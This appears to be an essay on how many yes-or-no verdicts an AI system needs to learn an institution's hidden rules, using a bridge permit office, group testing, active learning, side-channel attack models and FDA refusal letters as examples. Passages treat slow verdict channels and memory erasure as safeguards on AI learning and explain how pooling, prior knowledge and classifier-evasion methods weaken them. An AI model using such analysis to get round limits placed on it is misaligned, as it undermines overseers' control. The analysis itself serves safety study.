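Testing one feature at a time could take 99 submissions. Each single-feature design has a 97% chance of approval, so the first verdict provides only 0.19 bits of information. Group testing, which puts many features into one design, is much faster. An approval shows that all of them are acceptable, while a rejection shows that at least one is not. The method was first used to screen pooled blood samples for disease.

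A simple version works by halving:

1. The system submits a design with 50 of the 100 features. If the office rejects it, those 50 include an unacceptable feature. If the office approves it, all three are in the other 50.
2. The system takes a group that must contain an unacceptable feature and tests half of it. It repeats this until one feature remains, which takes at most seven verdicts in total.
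3. It sets that feature aside and searches the rest for the second, then the third.

This takes at most 21 verdicts, three more than the counting bound. The size of the groups affects how much information each verdict carries. A design with 20 randomly chosen features has a 51% chance of approval, so its verdict carries almost one bit. With seven features, the chance is 80% and the verdict carries 0.72 bits. A system that always submitted designs with an 80% chance of approval would therefore need at least 24 verdicts.

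In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a similar case in which a doctor wants to identify a bacterium and each drug works against a known set of species. A drug that works against about half of the remaining candidates is the most informative. A drug that works against all of them would cure the patient but give the doctor no information about the species.

More complicated objections need not take many more bits. If the office objected to three pairs of features, but accepted each feature on its own, there would be about 20 billion possible rules. The logarithm of that number is 34.2 bits, about twice as many as before.

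### A weighted score

A decision rule that weighs several features against each other is not necessarily harder to learn, although it is harder to describe. For example, an office might compare a weighted sum of ten scores with a threshold, and the system might know neither the weights nor the threshold.

If the system can submit any combination of scores, it can set nine of them to zero and use bisection to find the value at which the tenth alone earns approval. Learning theorists call a freely constructed submission a membership query. In the earlier example, where the office approves a bridge if 3 × stiffness + 4 × drainage is at least 40, the system would find that stiffness alone must reach 13.3 and drainage alone must reach 10. Those two values determine the boundary. With ten features, the system would need to find ten values. Finding each to one part in 1,000 takes ten verdicts, so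 finding all ten takes 100 verdicts, or two years at the permit office. The counting bound is also 100, because the ten values together contain 99.7 bits.

Real bridges can't have zero drainage, so the system may have to choose from a pool of feasible designs. The VC dimension d, which is 11 for a weighted score on ten features, then limits how much there is to learn. On n designs, such rules can produce at most (en/d)ᵈ different patterns of approvals and rejections, where e is about 2.718. For 10,000 designs, that is about 2^124 patterns, compared with 2^10,000 for unrestricted verdicts, so the system needs at most 124 bits to predict every verdict.

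How quickly the system can get those bits depends on how the designs are distributed. A standard method, CAL (named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), keeps track of every rule that fits the transcript so far. It submits only designs on which those rules disagree, because it can already predict the verdict on any other design.

The disagreement coefficient measures how well this works. Consider all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of designs. The share of designs on which at least one of them differs from the true rule may be larger than r. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to r, over all values of r. For a span limit with evenly distributed spans, the coefficient is 2, because the limit could be too high or too low, and each error could affect a different share r of designs. When the coefficient is small, the number of submissions grows roughly with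 d log(1/ε) rather than d/ε, where ε is again the share of designs on which the system may still be wrong.

Even a weighted score on two features can have a very large coefficient. Suppose all the feasible designs lie on a circle when plotted by those features, and the office's boundary cuts off just one of them. Approval of any other design rules out only that design, so the system has to test them one by one. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, note that rules of this kind have an unbounded star number, which is the largest number of designs a learner might have to check separately in this way. If the system could submit designs from well outside the circle, it could find the direction of the boundary by bisection.

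*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar result for a rule that sets a limit on one of d measurements, when the system doesn't know which one. With a pool of n designs, the number of submissions needed grows with d + log n in the worst case. For 100 measurements and 1,000 possible limits on each, the counting bound is only 17 verdicts. But if every design in the pool is extreme in just one measurement, the system has to try the measurements one at a time. Group testing avoids this by testing several measurements with one design.

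### One acceptable combination

In the last example, a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, and the office approves only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Specifying the rule takes 20 bits, so if each verdict gives at most 1 bit, the counting bound is 20 verdicts.

No method comes close to that. Each submission tests a single combination, so the first verdict provides only 0.00002 bits on average. A thousand rejections rule out a thousand combinations, which provides 0.0014 bits. On average, the system would need about 524,000 submissions, which the permit office would take more than 10,000 years to process. If the office judged each of the 20 choices separately and the system could test one choice per submission, 20 verdicts would be enough.

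Wei (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search*, describes the same problem as a search for one marked page in a library. The data-processing inequality implies that extra computing power doesn't help. Wei also shows that the counting argument gives a realistic answer when it uses the information each look actually provides. The searcher must then look at at least 63% of the pages before the results can be sure to identify the marked one. A password check works similarly. Bultan (2021) notes in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* that an efficient attacker adapts by never repeating a guess.

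According to *What Response Marginals Miss*, a learner that gets yes-or-no answers of this kind and may fail with probability δ needs (1 − δ)H − 1 queries for H candidates. Accepting a 50% failure rate saves about 524,000 submissions here, but only one in the search for the span limit.

| Rule | Information in the rule | Counting bound | Verdicts with a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span limit, to one part in 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 10 | 10 |
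| Three unacceptable features among 100 | 17.3 bits | 18 | 21 at most |
| Weighted score on ten features | 99.7 bits | 100 | 100 |
| One acceptable combination among 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 20 | 524,000 on average |

The weighted score contains five times as much information as the single combination, but the system can learn it about 5,000 times faster. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how well an office can keep it secret. Secrecy depends more on whether the system can find submissions that divide the remaining possible rules fairly evenly. The disagreement coefficient, which reflects this difference, is 2 for the span limit and about 524,000 for the single combination.

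The number of submissions needed also depends on which case the office returns when a proposed rule is wrong. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that proposes a whole rule and, if it is wrong, receives a case that the rule gets wrong. If the proposed rule and the true rule each approve only one combination, they disagree about just those two. An unhelpful office could always return the combination the learner proposed, which would rule out only that candidate. If the office picked one of the two at random, it would reveal the right combination half the time, and the learner would need only two wrong proposals on average.

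### Uncertainty after each verdict

Köpf and Basin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* gives a way to track this process one answer at a time. In their model, an attacker tries to discover a machine's secret key by choosing messages to send and observing something about each response, such as how long it takes. For an office, the decision rule corresponds to the key, submissions to the messages and verdicts to the responses.

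Each submission divides the remaining rules into groups by the verdict they would produce. The verdict shows which group contains the true rule, and the attacker then chooses a submission that divides that group. A complete strategy is a tree that specifies the next submission after every possible sequence of verdicts. In one example with four keys, the first message separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the second separates the two keys that remain.

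Köpf and Basin (2011) express the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. This function, Φ(n), is the average uncertainty left after n steps of the best possible strategy. For the single acceptable combination, with N = 2²⁰,

Φ(n) = (1 − n/N) log₂(N − n)

The system has found the combination with probability n/N, in which case no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, N − n combinations are still equally likely.

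| Verdicts | Time at the permit office | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 50 | 1 year | 19.999 |
| 10,000 | 200 years | 19.8 |
| 262,144 | 5,200 years | 14.7 |
| 524,288 | 10,500 years | 9.5 |

For the span limit, Φ(n) falls from 9.97 bits to 4.97 after five verdicts and to zero after ten. An office that knew Φ(n) for its own rule could tell how much a system might have learned after any number of verdicts, which it couldn't tell from the total number of bits in the rule.

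Köpf and Basin also measure uncertainty by the average number of guesses an attacker would still need. This measure can be more useful in cryptography, because an attacker may be able to test the remaining keys without contacting the machine again. But a system learning an office's rule usually has to make a submission to test each guess.

In the model, the attacker knows which verdict every possible rule would give on every submission and has unlimited computing power. Finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation, which grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Bultan describes a greedy search that looks only one step ahead and needs much less computation. For the span limit, this search picks the same submissions as bisection. But a system that knows little about institutions may not know which rules are possible, and then it can't construct either kind of strategy.

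### Right or wrong, with many possible answers

A verdict can also carry much less than a bit when the applicant must choose among many options and the office says only whether the choice was right. Suppose each of 20 types of bridge has to go through one of 32 procedures, and the office rejects any file that uses the wrong one but doesn't say which one is right. A first guess is right one time in 32, so the verdict carries 0.2 bits, while being told the right procedure would provide 5 bits.

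*PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) works out how many examples a learner needs in this situation when cases arrive at random. Earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of up to K, the number of options. The new bound is tight apart from logarithmic factors. It grows with B/ε, where B is the bandit DS dimension, which adds up the alternatives the learner has to rule out in each type of case. Here B is 20 × 31 = 620. If the office named the right procedure each time, the corresponding figure would be 20.

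An older method guesses at random among all K options, so it needs about K tries to find one correct answer. Hanneke and colleagues use the correct guesses to train a predictor that narrows the options for each case to about K/2. The learner then guesses only from that shorter list and repeats these steps until one option remains. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), a follow-up, shows that the number of extra tries needed to be more certain can differ greatly between sets of rules with the same dimension.

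If the system could choose which type of bridge to submit, it would need about 16.5 tries for each type, or 329 in total. The rule contains 100 bits, so this total is only about three times the counting bound of 100 submissions. If each submission could instead test whether the right procedure was among any 16 of the 32, the system could use balanced questions like those Hutton and colleagues studied and would need 100 submissions.

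### Learning one fact about the rule

Many questions about an office don't require learning its whole rule. Ajarra and Basu study auditors who want to know whether a decision model, such as a bank's loan model, treats groups of people differently. They measure what the auditor learns about the model's identity as

log₂(models possible before the audit / models still possible)

If an audit cuts 1,000 possible models to 20, it has revealed 5.64 bits. With yes-or-no answers, that takes at least six questions.

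Ajarra and Basu compare an auditor that tries to reconstruct the model with one that sees only the differences between the model's decisions for members of different groups. In tests on data about criminal reoffending, credit and students, the second auditor learned much less about which model it was auditing. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated unfairness more accurately than the first, although the first had almost no error when it identified the model exactly.

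A system can also learn simple statistics without knowing the form of the rule. Estimating an approval rate of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 randomly chosen files, even if the rule is too complicated for the system ever to reconstruct. That is more files than it takes to learn the weighted score, because random files are a slow way to learn.

### What real submissions change

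The calculations so far assume that the system can submit whatever is most informative. Most applicants want approvals, but a bisection search produces a rejection half the time. A system can avoid some rejections by submitting spans that are more likely to pass.

| Chance of approval for each bridge | Fewest verdicts to find the span limit | Rejections among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
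| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 95% | 35 | 2 |

At the extreme, the system could start with the shortest span and increase it one step at a time. It would get at most one rejection but might need 999 submissions. Seeking approvals therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, and the system also gets some useful permits.

If a bridge design costs $10,000 to prepare and file, finding the span limit by bisection costs $100,000, learning the weighted score costs $1 million, and finding the single acceptable combination costs about $5 billion. A system that submits only designs it would have prepared anyway pays nothing extra for the information but has less control over what it learns.

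The system also can't test every part of the rule, because there may be no site or client for a bridge near the limit. If every site is less than 20 metres wide and the limit is 35, the system will never find the limit, but it won't need to. It can't test features that every bridge must have either, because it can't leave out the foundations, for example, to see whether the office objects.

### Submitting in batches

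Bisection depends on seeing each verdict before choosing the next submission. Phan, Bang and colleagues illustrate this in *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* with a secret number from 1 to 6 and a program whose resource use shows whether the secret is at least as large as a number the attacker enters. An attacker who tries 4 first, and then 5 or 3 depending on the result, can divide the six possible secrets into four groups, while one who has to choose both numbers in advance can divide them into only three. The information learned is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, which is 2 bits for the first attacker and 1.58 for the second.

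The gap is much larger for the span limit. If the system must submit its files in rounds and sees the verdicts only after each round, it needs the following number of submissions in the worst case.

| Rounds | Submissions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

Most of the benefit of adapting comes from the first few rounds. With r rounds and a single limit among n designs, the number of submissions grows roughly with r × n^(1/r). Black and colleagues prove a general version for rules made up of many such limits.

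Submitting in batches takes more submissions than bisection but can save time. If the permit office's waiting times are fixed, the system can infer each verdict after a month, so bisection takes ten months. If it instead fills all five places at once, each batch divides the remaining range into six parts. The system has to wait up to two months for all the places to become free again, but it needs only four batches to find the limit, which takes at most seven months.

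Batching is much less of a problem for group testing. If the system prepares 35 designs and includes each of the 100 features in each design with a probability of about 21%, the verdicts will identify the three unacceptable features more than nine times in ten. That is 14 more submissions than the halving method's maximum, but the system can choose all 35 designs before seeing any verdicts.

When only one combination is acceptable, submitting designs in batches doesn't change the number of submissions needed, because a system learns little from a rejection except not to try the same design again. Wei finds that parallel searchers reduce the time only in proportion to their number. A thousand systems that shared their verdicts, each with its own five places at the permit office, would still need about ten years on average.

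## Why few bits can be enough: prior knowledge, memory and changing rules

The counting bound treats all N possible rules as equally likely, but a system that knows something about the office can dismiss many of them before it submits anything. If R is the office's rule and K is what the system already knows, the uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy H(R|K). The number of verdicts n must then satisfy

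n ≥ H(R|K) / b

where b is still the most information that a verdict carries on average. Lu and colleagues compare an agent that will play one of a known set of arcade games with one that will control a robot in any physical setting. With 50 possible games, the first agent has at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, to learn. For the second, the number becomes intractably large.

### Two systems at the same office

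Suppose a system has read the national bridge code and thousands of published decisions, and has concluded that the permit office must be one of 16 equally plausible types. That leaves 4 bits to learn. At 0.72 bits per verdict, six verdicts could be enough. If the system can find four designs for which each type would give a different pattern of verdicts, it can file all four at once and know the type within a month.

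A second system starts with no information about codes or offices. It describes each bridge by 12 yes-or-no features, assigns every design an 80% chance of approval, and treats the verdicts on the 4,096 possible combinations of features as independent. Its uncertainty is about 0.72 bits per combination, or 2,957 bits in total. A year of verdicts provides 36 of those bits, about 1%.

| What the system assumes at the start | Bits to learn | Fewest verdicts | Time at the permit office |
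|---|---|---|---|
| The office is one of 16 known types | 4 | 6 | 6 weeks |
| The office objects to one pair of features | 6 | 9 | 9 weeks |
| Every combination is a separate question | 2,957 | 4,096 | 82 years |

The middle row describes a system that has no prior information about institutions but starts with a bias towards simple rules. If the rules are in fact simple, it learns almost as fast as the system that has read about institutions, because there are only 66 pairs of features. A system can therefore learn quickly without prior knowledge of people and offices.

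A prior can also be wrong. If the first system gives 99.9% of its probability to the 16 types and 0.1% to everything else, it needs about 10 bits of contrary evidence before the alternatives become as likely as the 16 types. If it gives the alternatives zero probability, no transcript will raise it.

Language models pretrained on human text start close to the first row. Their training data probably includes building codes, audits and complaints from applicants, so a limit of 36 bits a year may do little to stop them learning how an office works. A system trained only on mechanics and materials may start closer to the last row, where the same limit could hold it back for decades, unless the rule is simple or follows from the mechanics. Building codes are a difficult case for anyone building such a system, because they contain technical information an engineer needs but also record what institutions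 demand.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, examples of how hidden programs, formal languages and equations behaved, and asked it to work out the rule. On programs and formal languages, it did better at first than statistical methods designed for the task, possibly because of its prior knowledge. It stopped improving after about ten examples, while the statistical methods kept improving up to 100, so it left much of the information in the later examples unused.

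### Enough to act on

A system can often act well without knowing the whole rule. Rate-distortion theory, which began with Shannon, gives the fewest bits about X that a simplified version Z must keep if the average loss from using Z instead is to stay within D:

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over every Z with average loss at most D

In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy use this to design agents that aim for the simplest model of their environment that still supports near-optimal decisions. In their example, an environment is made up of many smaller ones, and the rewards in the nth are at most 1/n. A standard method keeps trying to learn all of them, but an agent that learned only the first few would finish much sooner and lose little reward.

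How many bits a simpler goal saves depends on the goal. For the office with 2,957 bits of uncertainty, predicting verdicts with mistakes allowed on 5% of combinations still takes 4,096 × (H(0.2) − H(0.05)), or 1,784 bits. Getting a permit takes far fewer, because the system needs only one combination that passes. When a share u of combinations pass, finding one takes −log₂ u bits, which is 0.32 bits at u = 80%. The system can try different combinations until one passes, which takes 1.25 submissions on average, and use that combination for every later bridge. If 20 types of site each needed their own combination, the total would be 6.4 bits.

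A lenient office can therefore be easy to satisfy even if its full rule would take a lifetime to learn. But if an office accepts only one combination in 2²⁰, an applicant needs all 20 bits to get a permit.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a paper about evading classifiers such as spam filters, makes a similar distinction. A spammer only needs to find a message that passes the filter and is close to the one they wanted to send, which they can do without knowing the filter's weights. The paper gives efficient methods for finding such messages when the filter compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

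For the weighted score on ten features, learning the whole boundary to one part in 1,000 takes 99.7 bits. A system that only wants the cheapest change that will get a rejected bridge approved can need far fewer. If it knows what each improvement costs, and costs are proportional to the size of the change, the cheapest solution is to improve only the feature that adds most to the score per dollar. Identifying that feature takes 3.3 bits, and finding how much to improve it takes another 10.

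To find it, the system can:

1. Pick one feature and use bisection to find the smallest improvement that passes.
2. Try each other feature in turn with a change that costs slightly less than the best one so far.
3. Use bisection again only when one of these cheaper changes passes.

If the system tries the features in random order, this takes fewer than 40 verdicts on average, compared with 100 for the whole boundary. The system then knows how to get this bridge approved, but it may be bad at predicting verdicts on very different bridges.

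### What verdicts alone can't teach

Knowing how to get approvals is also different from understanding how institutions work. Let G be a general fact about an institution, such as whether it becomes stricter after public criticism. If G influences the verdicts Y only through the rule R, the data-processing inequality gives

I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;R)

The right-hand side measures how strongly the system's prior connects the general fact G to the rule. If the two are unrelated under the prior, the right-hand side is zero, and the system learns nothing about G however many verdicts it sees.

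Suppose eight of the 16 types of office answer to an elected mayor and the other eight to a board of engineers. Once the first system has identified an office's type, it can infer who is in charge. If that is a mayor, it can use what it learned from text about mayors to predict what the office will do before an election. The second system might detect that rejections rose in the spring, but it has no concept of an election to explain the rise. The 4 bits were useful to the first system because they helped it apply knowledge it already had.

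This is a reason to think a slow channel could work for a system that has never read about people. It is not a complete defence, because a system can exploit a pattern without understanding its cause. It could discover that designs with poor drainage pass more often at the end of the month without knowing that reviewers get tired. A flexible learner might also work out that some hidden condition in the office changes every few years, and learn to track it without forming the idea of an election.

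### Inferring a rule from yes or no

Experiments show how well language models learn from answers as sparse as an approval or rejection. Many build on a 1960 test by the psychologist Peter Wason, who showed participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule. They could propose other triples, and an experimenter answered only yes or no. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Of 29 participants, 21 eventually found it, but only six were right the first time they announced a rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers increasing by two" tends to try triples such as 8, 10 and 12. These also fit the real rule, so the answer is yes, and the person doesn't learn that the suspected rule is too narrow.

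In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models similar problems, with up to 45 turns each. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of the rules and took about 11 turns when it succeeded. Models tended to find more rules if they more often tested triples that didn't fit their current guess. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as trying the opposite of the previous example, raised the average success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%.

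*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers. In one game, a model saw three vertebrates and had to discover that the rule was "animals". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games within 20 turns and expected a yes in only 27% of its tests. Models without special training in reasoning expected a yes in 66% to 82% of their tests and solved at most 41% of the games.

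An applicant that files only designs it expects to pass is in the same position as the weaker models. It could get nearly every permit it asked for and never discover that the office would have accepted much more.

A model that chooses its tests well can learn a rule from very few answers. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a game about strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The model used software in which it wrote its theory as a program and checked it against the record of answers. It first guessed that acceptable strings end in "a", but the game rejected "ba". It then guessed that they start and end in "a", but the game accepted "ac". After 12 answers, six yes and six no, it had settled on the true rule, that a string must contain more a's than b's. It then classified eight new strings correctly.

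Twelve yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 4,096 rules. Far more rules about strings are possible, so the model must have started with strong expectations about which ones were likely. Some of these expectations came from earlier levels of the same game, and others probably came from pretraining. This was one level of one run. Without the software, the same model at the same reasoning effort did not finish the game in any of three attempts.

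Numerical scores can carry more information than verdicts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of their own attempts with a score for each. On an arithmetic puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a 90% success rate after 50 rounds, compared with 49% when the experimenters chose the best of its independent attempts. But GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, so it received no outside information, and the gain came from better use of its own knowledge. In a closer parallel to the permit office, a model tried to write the abstracts of papers that appeared after its training ended. Guided only by scores, it was still getting closer to the real text after 200 rounds.

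Tests with hidden rules also show how much a model gains from being told the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games unaided and 69 when it had a short description of the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 unaided. But knowing the rules helps little if the model can't use them. On the puzzles in *Witness* (2026), a description of the rules raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, but a smaller model's by only 2.1 points.

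Models have improved quickly at such tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, the models released in February and March 2026 scored under 1%, according to figures that Zeng and colleagues collected. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, though models score lower in the standard set-up. These games give much more feedback than a verdict does. After each action the model sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, which can carry up to 16,384 bits. Most of the grid usually stays the same, but a single screen can contain more information than years of the permit office's verdicts.

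### Memory and pooling

If the system forgets everything after each file, it starts every submission with the same prior and never learns more about the office than one verdict can provide. Erasing its memory can therefore serve as a safeguard. Limiting the size of the memory would protect much less, because the 36 bits in a year of verdicts fit into five characters of text once the system has worked out what the verdicts imply.

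What a system retains can matter more than its ability to reason. Song and colleagues found that a model performed worse when it could see only its last three attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests.

A good record can preserve a rule for a long time. In another game that Zeng and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra discovered how its character slides on ice and added the rule to its program. About 25,000 actions later, the model applied the rule in a new room, even though the software had condensed its working text at least 35 times by then. All 38 moves of its plan there worked as predicted.

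Memory can also preserve mistakes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent that failed once to combine two gems in a game and concluded that it should never combine gems of that level. It treated its list of recipes as complete, stopped experimenting and repeated the same plan. A system that recorded "the office rejects arches" after one clerical error might never submit another arch, and so never learn that the rule was wrong.

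If 1,000 deployments of a system share their transcripts, 36 bits a year for each becomes at most 36,000 for the group. The total is lower if the answers they receive repeat one another. If all 1,000 deal with the same office and there are only 4 bits to learn about it, sharing can only help them learn those 4 bits sooner than one system could.

Pooling helps most when the offices are partly alike. Suppose each of 1,000 offices follows a national practice that takes 100 bits to specify, plus local habits that take 4. A system working alone must learn 104 bits about its office, which takes at least 2.9 years. Together the systems must learn 100 + 4,000 = 4,100 bits, which could take as little as six weeks. A system that joins later can start with the 100 shared bits and learn only the remaining 4. It is then in the same position as the system that had read thousands of decisions, even if none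 of the 1,000 systems had read anything about institutions.

A system may learn less from answers another system collected than the number of bits suggests. Geng and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own queries, then gave the queries and answers to another copy of GPT-4o as plain observations. The second copy did worse on all three kinds of problem. Part of the benefit of choosing queries seems to come from forming a guess and testing it, which the second copy had not done.

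### When the rules change

When an office changes its rules or staff, what a system has learned about it goes out of date. A system that knows the whole rule can continue to know it only if verdicts provide information at least as fast as changes create uncertainty.

The system choosing among 16 types of office can easily keep up with changing rules. If there is a 50% chance each year that a new head will turn the office into one of the other 15 types, that possibility adds at most 2.95 bits of uncertainty a year, far less than the 36 bits that verdicts can provide.

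The system that treats all 4,096 combinations separately can't keep up with a changing rule. Suppose the office reconsiders a tenth of the combinations each year and announces which ones. Even someone who knew the whole rule would then face 296 bits of new uncertainty a year. The system learns the verdicts on 50 combinations a year and can no longer rely on a tenth of those it knew, so it can never have up-to-date answers for more than about 500 combinations, or 12% of the total.

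If the system can't choose what it submits, even a slow change can be a problem. Old verdicts help it to learn the rule but may no longer be correct. Suppose it uses only the latest m verdicts, the rule has VC dimension d, and a share Δ of files would get a different answer after each new verdict. Leaving out constant factors, the system's error rate is about

d/m + mΔ

The first term is the error from having too few verdicts, and the second is the error from using old ones. The total is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), which gives an error rate of 2√(dΔ). For the weighted score on ten features, d is 11. Keeping errors below 10% then requires a Δ of at most 0.00023, meaning that changes affect no more than about 1% of files a year. It also requires 220 verdicts, which take more than four years to collect. If 1,000 systems shared verdicts on the same rule, they could keep errors below the same limit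 with changes 1,000 times as fast.

Offices don't always announce rule changes, and clerical errors make unannounced changes harder to notice. Suppose errors reverse 10% of verdicts, the rules have a 1% chance of changing before each verdict, and after a change half the verdicts differ from what the system expects. A single surprising verdict is much more likely to be an error than a sign of change. The system would need three surprises in a row before a change became the more likely explanation.

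*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models cope with unannounced changes to a hidden rule. A model had to choose among four actions in invented cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. It could also make up cases and see how good each action would have been. Partway through, one factor in the rule was replaced by another, and the effect of a third was reversed.

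Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67% on a scale where random choices score zero and perfect ones score 100%. When the rule stayed the same throughout, scores rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The weakest models gained less than one point, since they had barely learned the first rule and the change therefore had little effect on their scores. Testing more cases did not guarantee a better result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 on average and scored 53%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tried 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the best at identifying what had changed, scoring 64%, although each case it tried gave it more information than an approval or a rejection would have.

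## Estimates for regulators, firms and markets

The permit office example assumes 50 answers a year and a rule as simple or stable as the calculation requires. Real institutions are messier, and they differ in how often they answer and how much each answer reveals. A drug company may get only two verdicts a year from its regulator, but each refusal comes with a long list of reasons. A supplier may answer an offer every week, but it may be bluffing. A stock-trading venue can answer thousands of times a day, but most of its answers depend on who was trading at that moment.

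### Drug approval in the United States

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA either approves the application or sends a complete response letter explaining why the agency can't approve it in its current form. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, which starts another review cycle.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts these decisions. The FDA aims to review priority applications in six months and standard ones in ten, and for some drugs it measures that time from two months after the application arrives. The median time to approval in 2025 was 8 months for priority applications and 12 for standard ones. The table applies the entropy formula to applications filed in fiscal 2024.

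| | Priority | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Original applications filed | 49 | 80 |
| Approved in the first cycle | 76% | 68% |
| Most bits in one first verdict | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Most bits in all first verdicts | 39 | 72 |

A company that files two standard applications a year gets at most 1.8 bits from their first verdicts, a twentieth of what the permit office's verdicts can provide. Someone who saw every company's first verdict would get at most 111 bits. The FDA also received 53 resubmissions that year, and each could add at most 1 bit, which raises the maximum to 164 bits.

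The approval shares are uncertain, because the report describes them in one place as shares of the applications filed and in another as shares of those approved. If the second description is right, fewer applications passed at the first attempt than the table suggests. The ceiling would change little, since 182 verdicts can't carry more than 182 bits. FDA's *DTS 2025 Annual Report* counts 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, and 85% of them passed in the first cycle, according to RAPS (2026), a news service for regulatory specialists. This more flattering figure has the same problem, because it leaves out every drug that the FDA had not approved by the end of the year.

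Original applications are a small part of the FDA's work. In fiscal 2024, companies also filed 297 efficacy supplements, such as requests to sell an approved drug for a new use, and 3,207 requests to change how they make an approved drug. A company with many drugs on the market could therefore get far more than two answers a year, although most would be about manufacturing.

Waiting times add little information. The FDA met its deadline for 120 of the 125 original applications from fiscal 2024 that had been decided or were overdue, so knowing whether an answer was on time provides at most 0.24 bits. Many of the first refusals in the report's case histories took between 9.9 and 10.1 months, so their timing mostly reflects the deadline.

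The deadlines also make a step-by-step search slow. A first review takes about ten months and the review of a major resubmission takes six, so the ten verdicts needed to find a span limit by bisection would take 64 months, even if the company answered every letter on the day it arrived. The FDA refused a combination of three HIV drugs from Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, eight times before giving it tentative approval in the ninth cycle, 78 months after Cipla first applied.

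### What an FDA refusal is about

The FDA can refuse a drug because it doesn't work, because it isn't safe or because an inspector found a problem at the factory. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, reports two counts of these causes. In a study of 151 first-cycle failures between 2000 and 2012, 85% of the FDA's letters cited problems with efficacy, safety or both. A third-party project labelled 284 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024 and found concerns about facility inspections in 58% of them, product quality in 43% and clinical evidence in 28%. The two samples show that an observer who knows only that the FDA refused a drug can easily misjudge what the agency thinks of it. They cover different kinds of drugs as well as different years, so the difference in results may not reflect a change in the FDA's priorities.

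For standard applications received in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, the FDA's first-cycle approval rate was between 62% and 67%. It was between 50% and 56% for the next four years, then rose to 68%. With roughly 80 to 100 standard applications a year, chance alone would rarely produce such a long dip. Pandemic travel restrictions delayed factory inspections, which may explain part of it. A system that learned from the earlier years would have been too optimistic about the next four, even if the FDA's scientific standards had stayed the same.

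Companies submit some drugs to both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an arrangement similar to the NeurIPS experiment. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), researchers at the two agencies, compared decisions from 2014 to 2016 and found that the agencies' initial decisions agreed 91% of the time. Under the method used for the conference, 9% disagreement implies at least 0.18 bits of noise per verdict, compared with 0.46 at NeurIPS in 2021. The agencies can apply different standards and sometimes received different data, so part of the disagreement is not noise.

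### The letters

FDA regulations require a complete response letter to describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified and, when possible, to recommend how the applicant might address them. The list can still be incomplete, because the FDA may send a letter before inspecting the factory.

These letters contain much more information than the verdict alone. In 2015, FDA researchers counted 687 separate reasons in 61 of them, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 guest column in Life Science Leader. That is about 11 reasons per letter. If the reasons came from a list of 100 possible problems, all equally common and unrelated to one another, there would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 11 of them, so a letter could carry 47 bits.

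Applicants have always received their own letters, but other companies usually had to rely on press releases. The FDA researchers found that the press releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons, or about 1.5 per letter. They included 16% of the statements about efficacy and 15% of those about safety, according to RAPS. With the same list of 100 problems, a press release provides 3.2 bits of information if it names one of the 11 reasons and 6.5 bits if it names two.

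Outsiders learned even less about applications that the FDA declined to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these letters, which gave 644 reasons for refusal. Applicants disclosed receiving 16 of the letters and revealed 35 of the reasons.

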